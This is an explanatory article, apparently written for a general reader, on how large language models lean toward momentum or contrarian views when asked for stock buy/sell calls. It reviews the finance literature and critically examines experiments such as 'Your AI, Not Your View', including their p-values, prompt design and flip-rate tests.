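# Momentum-following, contrarian and other investment biases in large language models

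## What would it mean for a language model to follow momentum or be contrarian?

A large language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that writes text in reply to text. People ask these models to forecast share prices and to say whether to buy or sell a stock. Researchers who repeatedly asked such questions found systematic leanings in the answers, which are called investment biases. When the prompt contained equally strong arguments for buying and selling, several models mostly took the contrarian side, which means betting against a recent price move. When the prompt contained only past returns, models mostly predicted that recent trends would continue, which is the momentum view.

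Surveys give very different figures for how many investors use AI, partly because they count different people. In autumn 2025 the French markets regulator, the AMF, found that 19% of people with stock-market investments use AI as a source of information before they invest. Among holders of any investment product, 8% said they often use AI to guide or change their investments, and 59% said they never do. The AMF's *Retail investors have become more independent and many already use artificial intelligence* (2025), a newsletter on the same survey, adds that 37% of those who use AI for investing have used it to find a product that suits their needs. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a release from Britain's financial regulator, reports that as of July 2026 four in five less experienced investors had used AI for help at least once. That figure is much higher, but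 the 666 respondents were all aged 18 to 40, and some were only considering an investment. In the same survey, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone.

### One stock, two calls

Suppose a share rises from $100 to $110 in a week. A momentum investor, also called a trend-following investor, expects the rise to continue and buys. A contrarian investor expects the price to lose some of that gain and sells. If the share had fallen to $90 instead, the momentum investor would sell and the contrarian would buy.

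A tester has to show a language model falling stocks as well as rising ones to distinguish momentum-following from a buy bias, a general tendency to recommend buying whatever the price has done. Both lead the model to answer "buy" after a rise, but a model with a buy bias also answers "buy" after a fall.

Extrapolation is the matching word for forecasts. It means forming an expectation by carrying recent returns forward, and a simple equation captures it:

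forecast of next return = a + b × last return

Suppose a share has just gained 10%. An investor who therefore expects it to gain another 3% next week, but would expect no change if the price had not moved, has a = 0 and b = 0.3. A positive b means a momentum forecast and a negative b means a contrarian one. Neither is a mistake in itself. A value of b can also be estimated from past data, and an investor over-extrapolates when their b is larger than the data justify. This is hard to judge because the b in the data changes sign depending on the period over which returns are measured.

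### The right answer depends on the horizon

Contrarian trading has historically done well over periods of a week. Lehmann (1988), in *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency*, tested a rule on all shares listed on the New York and American exchanges from 1962 to 1986. Every week the rule bought the shares that had done worse than average the week before and sold short the ones that had done better. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.) It closed every position a week later. Before trading costs, the rule made money in each of the 49 half-years in the data, and its average half-year profit was more than three times the standard deviation. The losers rebounded about twice as much as the winners slipped. The effect faded fast. When the rule used returns from two weeks earlier, it still made money before trading costs, but those costs wiped out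 the profit.

Jegadeesh (1990), in *Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns*, found the same reversal from one month to the next. Jegadeesh sorted stocks by a forecast built from their past monthly returns. Between 1934 and 1987, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 2.49% a month. This gap is larger than short-term reversal alone would produce, because the forecast also used the tendency of returns to repeat at longer lags, especially twelve months.

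Over three to twelve months, the momentum investor does better than the contrarian. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, ranked US stocks by their return over the past several months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short, and held both for three to twelve months. All 32 versions they tested on data from 1965 to 1989 made money, between 0.32% and 1.49% a month, and versions that ranked stocks on six months of returns earned about 1% a month. The weakest version ranked stocks on three months of returns and held them for three months. Its profit rose from 0.32% to 0.73% a month when Jegadeesh and Titman left a week between ranking and buying, because the gap keeps most of the short-term reversal, which reduces momentum profits, out of the holding period.

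A momentum portfolio chosen on six months of returns gained 9.5% on average over the next year, then lost more than half of that gain over the following two years. *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 1985) had already found a reversal over longer windows. De Bondt and Thaler picked the 35 best and 35 worst New York stocks of the previous three years and followed them for another three, repeating this for 16 separate periods between 1933 and 1980. The losers beat the market by 19.6% and the winners lagged it by 5.0%, a gap of 24.6% over three years. After the first twelve months the gap was only 5.4%, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the excess return came in Januaries, which they could not explain. When they sorted stocks on one year of returns instead of three, they saw no reversal.

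Momentum and the long-run reversal both appeared again in US data from the years after the original samples. *Short-Term Reversals and Longer-Term Momentum around the World*, by Jegadeesh, Luo and colleagues, still describes stock returns as reversing at short horizons and then slowly turning into momentum. Economists disagree mostly about the cause. Critics of De Bondt and Thaler argued that shares become riskier after heavy losses, so their later gains are only a reward for risk. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) adjusts for risk and company size and still finds losers ahead by 5 to 10% a year, with a stronger effect among small firms. Jegadeesh and Titman suspected that the weekly reversal may come from thin trading and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices rather than from overreaction.

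Two later findings limit the contrarian's short-term advantage. *Short-term Momentum* finds that last month's move reverses only in rarely traded stocks. In heavily traded stocks it continues, most strongly in the largest and most widely followed companies, which are presumably the ones people ask a chatbot about. In *The Long-Lasting Momentum in Weekly Returns*, Gutierrez and Kelley (2008) conclude that extreme weekly returns, such as a 10% rise, are "not extreme enough" because prices reverse briefly but then drift further in the original direction over the following year.

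So, based on historical averages, the share that rose from $100 to $110 has a slightly worse outlook than other stocks for the next week and a slightly better one for the next year. The answer to "Should I buy this stock?" therefore depends on how long the person plans to hold it. Even then, the averages come from portfolios of dozens or thousands of stocks, and news and chance have a much larger effect on one company's share price in a single week.

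### Human investors extrapolate

People asked for forecasts tend to project the recent past forward, as economists had established well before anyone tested language models for this. For the market as a whole, the main evidence is *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014), which compared six sources of investor expectations covering 1963 to 2011. The six moved closely together, and all rose after the market had risen. *The Return of Survey Expectations* (Shleifer, 2019) adds that respondents in the Gallup survey expected high returns when the past year's return had been high, while the return that followed was, if anything, low. Investors also acted on these expectations by moving money into equity funds. For single stocks, *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section* (Da, Huang and Jin, 2020) used contests on the website Forcerank, where participants ranked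 ten stocks by expected performance over the next week. Participants favoured recent winners and put most weight on the latest week; a return from four weeks earlier counted for only about 9% as much. Professionals did this less than amateurs. The stocks that participants ranked higher then did worse, and a portfolio that bet against the rankings earned about 18% a year after allowing for standard risk factors, momentum and short-term reversal. Researchers have since given the same ranking task to language models, as Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* recounts.

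The Forcerank result is a clearer case of error, because the forecasts and outcomes cover the same week and the same ten stocks. The error also occurs at a one-week horizon, where returns usually reverse. Da and colleagues point out that their weekly data don't bear directly on momentum over several months, where the same habit might harm an investor less.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text. Given a prompt, it assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software turns the scores into probabilities, randomly draws a token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce "buy" on one run and "sell" on the next.

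A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each token. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so lower temperatures favor the highest-scoring tokens more strongly. A model that answers "buy" 60% of the time and "sell" 40% at a temperature of 1 would answer "buy" 69% of the time at 0.5, 55% at 2, and practically 100% as the temperature approaches zero, even though the scores stay the same. Counting a model's answers to a question asked a hundred times therefore measures the temperature as well as the model's leaning, and a unanimous count at temperature zero may reflect only a very slight preference. Answers vary further when models write out a chain of reasoning first, since an early difference in wording can change the rest of the argument.

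The prompt matters just as much, because everything earlier in a conversation shifts the probabilities. A model that has just recommended one stock may answer differently about the next. Researchers usually avoid this by sending each question as a separate conversation, and the work that Markus' Academy summarises did so throughout.

Every model also has a training cutoff, the date its training text ends. It can learn about later events only from the prompt or a search tool. If researchers ask a model with a 2025 cutoff to "forecast" a share's return for March 2023, its training text may well include articles about what the share did that month. A good score would then reflect memory rather than foresight. Researchers get around this problem, called look-ahead bias, by using dates after the cutoff, hiding company names, or inventing the returns.

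### Three things that "bias" can mean

The word covers forecasts, trades and preferences between arguments, and each needs its own yardstick before anyone can call it an error.

A forecast can be judged against what happened, or against the best prediction someone could have made from the same data. De Bondt and Thaler pointed out that the term "overreaction" assumes some appropriate reaction. They had in mind Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move an existing belief. Bias shows up as a pattern in the errors over many forecasts; a single miss doesn't establish it, since even the best possible forecaster misses most weekly returns by a wide margin. If forecasts exceed outcomes on average, the forecaster is too optimistic. If they exceed outcomes mainly after prices have risen, and fall short after prices have dropped, the forecaster is over-extrapolating, because the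 error was predictable from information already available. Forecasts and outcomes must also cover the same horizon, so a twelve-month forecast that leans towards momentum is not an error merely because weekly returns reverse.

Trades are harder to interpret. Buying after a rise looks like trend-following, but the buyer may have had spare cash or wanted to spread risk. Selling after a rise looks contrarian, but many investors sell winners because they like to lock in a gain (the disposition effect), with no view on where the price will go. Da and colleagues prefer stated rankings to trading records for such reasons, noting that needs for cash and personal preferences both drive trades, and that people who cannot sell short cannot trade on a negative view of a stock they do not own. A trade should be compared with what a trader with the same information, holdings and goals would have done.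 Laboratory markets make this easier, because the experimenter sets the asset's fundamental value (what it is worth given its future payments and the interest rate) and can see when someone pays more than that. Even there, overpaying can make sense for a trader who correctly expects to sell at a still higher price.

A model has a preference between arguments if it keeps choosing one side when a prompt gives equally strong reasons to buy and to sell. Testers compare its choices with an even split over many trials, varying the order and wording of the arguments to make sure that neither determines the choice. A preference is not in itself a mistake. When the evidence is tied, always going against the trend is no less rational than tossing a coin, and later prices can't show that either was the wrong way to choose. The preference can still matter in practice, because a popular model would break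 the tie the same way for everyone who asks. It becomes an error of judgement if the model keeps to its side after the evidence has clearly shifted to the other.

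## Which side do models take when the arguments for buying and selling are balanced?

In the main experiment on this question, five of the six models favoured the contrarian argument, by margins that ranged from moderate to very large, and the sixth split almost evenly. For this experiment, reported in *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) gave each model equally strong reasons to buy and to sell the same stock and counted its choices. Because the evidence was balanced, a steady lean in the answers must come from the model's training or from an unintended feature of the prompt. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) later used the same basic method on five models in *Your AI, On a Dial*, but did not compare momentum and contrarian arguments.

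### Building a tied case

Lee and colleagues started with 427 companies that had long belonged to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, invent eight arguments for each company, or 3,416 in total. Four were for buying and four for selling. On each side, two arguments were about events, such as a new contract, and two relied on figures, such as profit margins. Each had to include a prediction that the share price would move by exactly 5% as a result.

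Because the news is invented, no model's training data can include the shares' reaction to it, so look-ahead bias isn't the concern it is in tests on historical prices.

One prompt concerned Diamondback Energy, a Texas oil producer. The reasons to buy were that the company had agreed a joint venture that would cut the cost of handling water at its wells, and that its shares were cheaper relative to profits than those of similar producers. The reasons to sell were that some recently acquired drilling land was producing less than expected, and that the company had protected only 35% of its coming output against a fall in the oil price, compared with 60% at its peers. Each reason came with its 5% price effect. The prompt then asked for a final decision and a short justification, and ruled out "hold" as an answer.

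The model in this example chose to buy and explained that the two positive effects outweighed the two negative ones, although two gains of 5% and two losses of 5% cancel out. The explanation is also a poor guide to how the model decided, because the prompt asked for the decision before the reason. A model that does no reasoning before it answers writes its justification only after it has written "buy".

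Lee and colleagues ran ten trials per stock, shuffling the arguments between trials, for a total of 4,270 decisions per model. The six models were GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Llama 4 Scout (Meta), DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) and Mistral-24B (Mistral). Their preference score for a stock is the number of buy decisions minus the number of sell decisions, divided by the number of trials, so eight buys and two sells give 0.6.

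### Why momentum needs its own design

Every company belongs to a sector, so a tester can compare sectors by grouping the stocks. Grouping stocks doesn't work for momentum and contrarian views, because either view can be a reason to buy or sell. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts in which one argument took the momentum view of a stock and the other took the contrarian view, again with a stated effect of 5% each.

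In the Apple example, the share price has been falling. The momentum argument is that the price has dropped below its 50-day average amid heavy trading, so trend-following funds will push it down another 5%. The contrarian argument is that the relative strength index, a common gauge of recent gains and losses, shows that the selling has gone too far, so the price will rebound by 5%. An answer of "buy" therefore counts as contrarian and "sell" as momentum-following.

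Lee and colleagues used each view as an argument for buying in half the prompts and for selling in the other half. If every prompt had described a falling stock, a model with a buy bias would have looked contrarian. With the balanced prompts, a model that always answers "buy" sides with the contrarian argument when the stock has fallen and with the momentum argument when it has risen, so it sides with each view 50% of the time. A model that always answers "sell" also scores 50-50.

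The same reasoning works for a model with a milder buy bias. Let c be the share of "buy" answers when the contrarian argument is the one for buying, and m the share when the momentum argument is. Then:

contrarian win rate = (c + 1 − m) / 2

momentum win rate = (m + 1 − c) / 2

contrarian lead = c − m

The contrarian lead is therefore how much more often the model buys after a fall than after a rise. A model that buys 90% of the time after falls and 50% of the time after rises has a lead of 0.4. It also buys 70% of the time overall, but subtracting the two rates cancels out that general tendency to buy.

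A strong buy bias can hide part of a contrarian preference, because no model can buy more than 100% of the time. If a model buys in 81% of all trials, it must buy in at least 62% of those where the stock has risen, so its lead cannot exceed 0.38. Park and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout bought about 81% of the time on ordinary balanced prompts. If it did the same here, its lead of 0.29 was about three-quarters of the maximum, and ranking the models by their leads would understate how contrarian it is.

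### The contrarian lead, model by model

The table shows Lee and colleagues' results. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the model had no preference. The win rates can be calculated from the leads because one of the two views had to win each trial.

| Model | Contrarian argument wins | Contrarian lead | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 0.68 | 0.037 |
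| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 0.40 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral-24B | 65% | 0.31 | 0.579 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 0.03 | 0.690 |

No model favoured momentum. The models come from six companies in three countries, so a peculiarity of one company's training is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the strength of the preference for the contrarian answer varies widely. In tied cases, Qwen3-235B gives the contrarian answer about five times out of six, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gives it close to half the time.

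Lee and colleagues treat four of the leads as statistically significant and accept that those of Mistral-24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash may be due to chance. They interpret the p-values in the usual way, but the p-values are hard to reconcile with the leads reported beside them.

### The p-values do not fit the leads

Qwen3-235B has by far the largest lead, but its p-value is larger than those of three models with smaller leads. Mistral-24B has a larger lead than Llama 4 Scout, but only Llama 4 Scout's is statistically significant. In a simple test against an even split, if two models make the same number of decisions, the one with the larger lead always gets the smaller p-value. So either the models made vastly different numbers of decisions, or the p-values come from a different kind of test.

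Lee and colleagues describe the test as a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones. Suppose a model made n decisions and had a contrarian lead of g. An even split would give each view n/2 wins, but the contrarian view won n(1 + g)/2 and the momentum view won n(1 − g)/2. Each count is therefore ng/2 away from its expected value. The chi-square statistic squares each of these distances, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

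χ² = 2 × (ng/2)² / (n/2) = n × g²

This makes it possible to calculate the number of decisions, n, from a published p-value. Mistral's p-value of 0.579 corresponds to a statistic of about 0.31, and dividing that by its squared lead of 0.093 gives an n of about 3. The same calculation gives about 9 decisions for Qwen and about 220 for Gemini. The other three models have p-values below 0.001, which would need at least 67 decisions for GPT-4.1, 130 for Llama 4 Scout and 168 for DeepSeek-V3.

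Three or nine decisions would be a tiny fraction of a test with 427 stocks. Qwen's published lead of 0.68 also could not have come from nine decisions, because a 7 to 2 split gives 0.56 and the next possible split, 8 to 1, gives 0.78. So even if Lee and colleagues had to discard nearly all of Qwen's answers, perhaps because they were in the wrong format, that would not explain the p-value.

Another common form of the chi-square test, which checks whether a model's choice of "buy" or "sell" depends on which view argues for buying, doesn't help either. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, its statistic is n × g² / [4p(1 − p)], where p is the overall share of "buy" answers. Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, this statistic is at least as large as the simpler one, so the implied number of decisions is the same or smaller.

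Repeated trials on one stock are not fully independent, and a careful test would allow for that. But even if all the trials on each stock counted as a single observation, Mistral's lead of 0.31 would have a p-value below one in a billion over the resulting 427 independent observations. Gemini's lead of 0.03 would have a p-value of 0.58, and would stay above the usual 0.05 threshold even over 4,270 independent observations.

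So the p-values for Qwen and Mistral cannot come from a plain chi-square test on close to the full set of trials. The sizes of the leads are better evidence than their reported significance. If the leads are right and each rests on hundreds of decisions, five models have a real contrarian preference on these prompts, including Mistral, which the published test leaves out. The number of wins for each view and the number of discarded answers would settle this for each model.

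### Sectors and company size

To study sectors and company size, Lee and colleagues used the ordinary balanced prompts again. Preference scores differed far more between models than between sectors. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 in all eleven sectors, and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.63 and 0.84. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B scored roughly between 0.3 and 0.55, and Qwen3-235B scored somewhat higher.

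In Lee and colleagues' scores, technology ranked first only for DeepSeek-V3. Energy ranked first for Llama, Gemini and GPT-4.1, utilities for Qwen, and basic materials for Mistral. Technology was near the top for several of these models but below the middle of the range for GPT-4.1. These scores only modestly support the paper's summary that most models tend to prefer technology stocks.

They then compared each model's highest-scoring sector with its lowest-scoring one and found a significant difference for four of the six. This comparison makes significance too easy to reach, because eleven sectors form 55 possible pairs, and the most extreme pair would often look different by chance even if the sectors did not differ at all. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 55, which gives about 0.0009. Only Llama's p-value, reported as below 0.001, could meet that threshold.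 The others were 0.003 for Qwen, 0.014 for DeepSeek and 0.035 for Gemini.

The evidence on size is stronger. Lee and colleagues sorted the companies into four groups by market value. DeepSeek's score fell steadily from 0.86 for the largest companies to 0.67 for the smallest, and Qwen's fell from 0.58 to 0.46. Gemini's fell from 0.53 in the top group to 0.37 in the third before rising slightly. These three differences remain significant after the same correction, which here covers only six pairs of groups. GPT-4.1's score barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.40. All the companies are in the S&P 500, so the test doesn't cover small companies in the ordinary sense.

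Lee and colleagues attribute the size result to popularity. Large companies appear more often in training text, so a model may form firmer views about them. In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had several Qwen models compare about 150 US stocks with one another and calculated the models' confidence from the scores behind each answer. Confidence rose with a company's size and valuation. This fits the popularity explanation, but a model can be confident about a company without expecting its shares to rise.

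### A high score does not mean that a model likes the stock

The scores in the first version of *Your AI, Not Your View* have no sign, so they show how consistent a model is but not whether it prefers to buy or sell. A stock that a model buys in nine trials out of ten scores 0.8, and so does a stock that it sells in nine out of ten. DeepSeek's 0.86 for the largest companies means that it usually gave the same answer about each of them, but doesn't show whether that answer was "buy".

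Dropping the sign also means that an indifferent model scores above zero on average. If a model tossed a fair coin in each of ten trials, the average gap between buys and sells would be about 2.5, for a score of 0.25. GPT-4.1's average of about 0.42 is what a model would get if it leaned 70 to 30 in either direction on every stock. That is a real lean, but a milder one than 0.42 would suggest if the baseline were zero.

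Park and colleagues repeated the balanced test on the same 427 stocks but kept the sign of each score, so their scores run from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Llama 4 Scout scored +0.62, so most of its consistent answers were "buy". Qwen3-8B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3-235B, scored +0.58, and DeepSeek-R1-14B scored +0.10. Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model, scored 0.00, and Mistral-24B scored −0.03.

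Mistral's original scores of around 0.4 imply that it leaned towards buying or selling on many individual stocks, but its signed score of nearly zero means that buys and sells were almost equal across the whole list. It probably leans towards buying some stocks and selling others, although the two tests differed in some details. An investor who asks about one company could still get a lopsided answer from a model whose overall score is neutral.

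Park and colleagues also handled uncertainty better, calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole stocks so that repeated trials on one company didn't count as independent evidence. Llama's interval ran from +0.59 to +0.65, and Mistral's from −0.07 to +0.02. Six of the eight people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, so the second is not an independent replication.

The teams also have a public leaderboard on the website of LinqAlpha, a New York company that employs some of their members. At the end of July 2026, Mistral-24B had the lowest bias score of the open-weight models listed there (models whose parameters anyone can download). That agrees with its near-zero result in the later paper. But the score measures overall leaning, so it is little evidence of whether Mistral still prefers contrarian arguments. A contrarian model can buy after falls and sell after rises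 equally often, which leaves it with no overall leaning.

### Equal percentages, unequal arguments

All of these results assume that the arguments for buying and selling are equally strong. The arguments are matched only on the size of the predicted price change, 5%, and a reader could reasonably find one 5% prediction more convincing than another. For example, one sample argument for buying Microsoft is that the shares will rise when the company announces a new quantum-computing service. The other is that a partnership will support a similar rise over the next six months. An investor might prefer the quicker gain, or might doubt the quantum service and trust the partnership. Neither argument includes a probability that its prediction will come true.

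The instructions for the momentum test were uneven in a more specific way, because they linked only the contrarian view to value. They described the momentum view to Gemini 2.5 Pro as following recent signals from prices and trading flows, and the contrarian view as opposing the trend and emphasising "mean-reversion/value". A contrarian argument could therefore claim that a share had become cheap relative to what the company is worth, which is a different kind of reason from its recent price. A model that sided with such an argument might have been responding to value rather than to the idea that prices reverse.

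A contrarian argument also tends to include a response to the momentum argument, while the reverse is less common. In the Apple example, the contrarian argument includes a reason why the sharp fall has gone too far, but the momentum argument predicts a further fall with no reason why a rebound is unlikely. Readers often find a case more persuasive when it addresses the opposing one, and language models may have learned the same habit from human writing. One example can't show how common this difference was among the arguments, but testers could check its effect by adding a rebuttal to the momentum argument in half the prompts and seeing whether the contrarian lead shrinks.

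Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the evidence, so the experiment can't separate a preference for contrarian arguments from a preference for the way that model writes them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's own biases may have affected the evidence. The concern is greatest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from the same family. It had the smallest lead of the six models, 0.03. It may have no preference between the two views, or it may share Gemini 2.5 Pro's standards for which arguments are equally strong. Repeating the test with arguments by GPT-4.1 or human analysts would help to decide between these explanations, because a contrarian lead that came from the tested models would remain when the writer changed.

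The prompt gives no investment horizon either. Historically, prices have tended to reverse over a week but show momentum over longer periods, so the contrarian side has often been right about the next week and wrong about the next year. The contrarian choice is therefore defensible if the prompt is read as a question about a short-term rebound. The lead is evidence of a preference, but it could be called an error only if the prompt specified a horizon.

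### What happens when a model cannot say "hold"

A human analyst who saw equally good arguments for and against a stock would probably recommend holding it, or not buying it. The balanced prompt deliberately excludes that answer because a model might choose "hold" almost every time, and then the test wouldn't show whether it leans toward buying or selling.

Counting forced answers can make a slight preference look like a strong one, especially at a temperature of zero. Park and colleagues used that temperature in their experiments, so only a change in the prompt, such as a new order of arguments, could produce a different answer about the same stock.

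Lee and colleagues have some evidence on how firm the choices were. For two of the models they looked at the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" behind each answer and calculated their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −P(buy) × log₂ P(buy) − P(sell) × log₂ P(sell)

Entropy is 1 when the two answers are equally likely, about 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and 0 when one is certain. On balanced prompts, GPT-4.1 had high entropy and DeepSeek-V3 had very low entropy. The ban on "hold" therefore often forced GPT-4.1 to choose when it was close to indifferent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured one answer even though the evidence was tied, so its preference is not just a by-product of the forced choice. Lee and colleagues used flip rates to measure separately whether such a model changes its answer once the evidence favours the other side.

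Models that reason at length before answering may recognize that the evidence is tied. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model could calculate an answer by comparing the percentages, in which case the test would measure arithmetic more than bias. But when the percentages cancel out, arithmetic doesn't produce a decision, and the model has to break the tie some other way. In an example from Park and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-14B considered two good and two bad pieces of news about Exxon Mobil and wrote that it was "a bit torn" because the two sides were balanced. It then chose to buy, on the grounds that strong earnings might outweigh temporary problems. Its score across all the stocks was only +0.10, well below those of Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-8B, but comparing one reasoning model with a few others can't show that the reasoning caused the difference.

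### The order of the options can decide a close call

A model may also break a tie by position, favouring whatever came first or last in the prompt. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 which of two companies was the better investment. They used 18 large US technology and media firms, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, and asked about ten criteria, such as growth, risk and dividends. They presented every pair in both orders, with two wordings of the question and four descriptions of the model's role, and repeated each version three times, which produced 73,440 observations.

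For each company, the researchers compared how likely the model was to choose it when its name came first and when it came second. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, coming first typically raised a company's probability of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. An effect that large leaves little room for the companies themselves to affect the choice. In the model with 7 billion parameters, the effect ranged from 23 to 83 points.

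Order had much less effect on the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. On eight of the ten criteria, the typical effect was either close to zero or about two points, but it was still 8 points for financial health and 28 points for risk. Putting the criterion before the company names in the question cut the effect for risk to 6 points. Changing the model's role could also create a large effect. With no particular role, order had almost no typical effect on its answers about growth, but when the model was given the role of a conservative investment adviser, the company named second gained about 49 points.

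Using a larger model therefore doesn't fully prevent order effects, and a test that uses only one wording may miss a large effect that appears with another. All three models are small by current standards and come from one family, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the much larger systems that most people use.

Balanced prompts are especially exposed to position bias because they are designed to make the two sides as close as possible. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) looked at choices between options with different average payoffs and levels of risk, and found that position mattered mostly when the two options were close in value. This makes sense, because a small bias toward one position can't change the choice when one option is clearly better.

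The ban on ties adds to the problem, as an example from outside finance shows. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed which summary the model chose in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most stable model, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor to one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested.

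Shuffling the arguments stops order effects from consistently favoring one side, but doesn't remove them from individual answers. A model that always sided with the first argument would buy in about half the trials and sell in the other half, scoring nearly the same as a model that chose at random. A low preference score can therefore hide a strong dependence on order.

In the momentum test, each view supports buying half the time, but this does not control for the order of the arguments. The template that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed put the momentum argument before the contrarian one. If the prompts kept that order, a model that favoured the second argument would look contrarian whether the stock had risen or fallen. Only shuffling the arguments rules this out, so a repeat of the test should report the contrarian lead separately for each order.

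The order of the permitted answers can also matter. The prompt that Lee and colleagues used named "buy" before "sell", so a model that tended to choose the first option would appear biased towards buying. Such a tendency can't explain the contrarian lead, because a general tendency to answer "buy" cancels out in the momentum test, but it could affect the scores for sectors and company size. Park and colleagues alternated the order of the two answers and randomised the order of the arguments, and Llama 4 Scout still scored +0.62.

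## Does stronger opposing evidence change a model's call?

Models almost always change their call when every argument in the prompt opposes it, but much less often when even one argument supports it. Lee and colleagues found this in the second half of *Your AI, Not Your View* by taking preferences that each model had shown on balanced prompts, strengthening the case against them, and counting how often the model changed sides. They interpret the results as confirmation bias, which means giving evidence that agrees with an existing belief more weight than it deserves. Much of the pattern would also appear if a model weighed every argument fairly but started with a strong opinion.

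### More arguments on the other side

In the volume test, the opposing arguments outnumber the supporting ones, for example by three to two, and each argument still predicts a 5% price move. The result for each stock is a flip rate:

flip rate = trials in which the model abandons its earlier preference / all trials

A model that initially favoured buying a stock but then sells it in four out of ten trials has a flip rate of 0.4.

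One prompt concerned Halliburton, an oil-services company that the model had preferred to buy. The reason to buy was that new technology would raise profit margins. The two reasons to sell were that price pressure in North America was squeezing the drilling division and that heavy spending had left less cash for debt payments. The model still chose to buy. Its explanation mentioned "some pressures" in the drilling division and then returned to the improvement in margins.

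When the prompt contained only opposing arguments, all six models had flip rates near 1.0. The rates dropped sharply once the prompt included any supporting argument, even though opposing arguments always outnumbered supporting ones. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences on ordinary balanced prompts, flipped least, especially when the opposing majority was narrow. Qwen3-235B also resisted narrow majorities. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash flipped more often.

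Lee and colleagues conclude that models with stronger preferences are more stubborn, but part of this link arises because the models already differ on tied prompts. Energy was the favourite sector of both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, with preference scores of 0.48 and 0.96, which correspond to splits of roughly 74 to 26 and 98 to 2. On a tied prompt, GPT-4.1 therefore went against its usual choice about a quarter of the time, while Llama almost never did. To compare how strongly two models respond to evidence, a tester should measure how much each model's flip rate rises above its level on tied prompts.

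### Bigger claims on the other side

The intensity test keeps the number of arguments on each side equal but gives the opposing ones a larger predicted price move. Lee and colleagues used it on momentum and contrarian views. When a model preferred the contrarian view, they kept the predicted move at 5% in the contrarian argument and set it at 6%, 8%, 10% or 15% in the momentum argument.

Flip rates rose gradually with the gap, but most models stayed below 60% even when the opposing effect was 10 percentage points larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had almost no contrarian lead, flipped much more than the others, while Qwen3-235B, which had the largest lead, was among the least likely to flip. Here too, the two models started from different points, as Gemini had already sided with momentum 49% of the time on tied prompts and Qwen only 16%.

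These results are harder to defend than those of the volume test. If one argument predicts a 5% rise and the other a 15% fall, the average prediction is a 5% fall, so "sell" is the natural answer. A model that gave its own prior forecast as much weight as each argument would need a prior forecast of more than a 10% rise to justify "buy". The smallest step is much weaker evidence, because a 5% rise and a 6% fall average out to a fall of only 0.5%.

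A model could also be right to buy if it rated the 15% fall less than a third as likely as the 5% rise. That is a large gap in likelihood, but bold predictions are often less believable than modest ones, and these arguments were only a sentence or two long.

Or a model might respond mainly to the wording of the arguments and very little to the percentages. That would be a serious weakness in an investment adviser, but not confirmation bias. Testers could check by raising the effect claimed in the supporting argument instead of the opposing one. A model that ignores the numbers would barely react to either change, whereas one with confirmation bias would react more when the larger number supported its view.

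### DeepSeek-V3 became less certain, GPT-4.1 more so

A model's answer can stay the same while its confidence falls. Lee and colleagues measured two models' confidence using entropy, which runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even split. When opposing arguments outnumbered supporting ones, DeepSeek-V3's entropy rose sharply from a very low level on balanced prompts, while GPT-4.1's fell from a high level.

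Lee and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek was experiencing something like cognitive dissonance. A simpler explanation is that both models moved in the same direction from different starting points. If the extra opposing evidence divides the odds of "buy" by four, a model that starts at 90% drops to 69%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.89. A model that starts at 50% drops to 20%, and its entropy falls from 1 to 0.72.

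So DeepSeek did respond to the opposing evidence, even when its answer stayed the same. Flip rates can fail to show this, partly because of the temperature setting. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments at a temperature of 0.6. A model with a 69% probability of answering "buy" at a temperature of 1 would answer "buy" 79% of the time at 0.6.

### When is it reasonable to hold firm?

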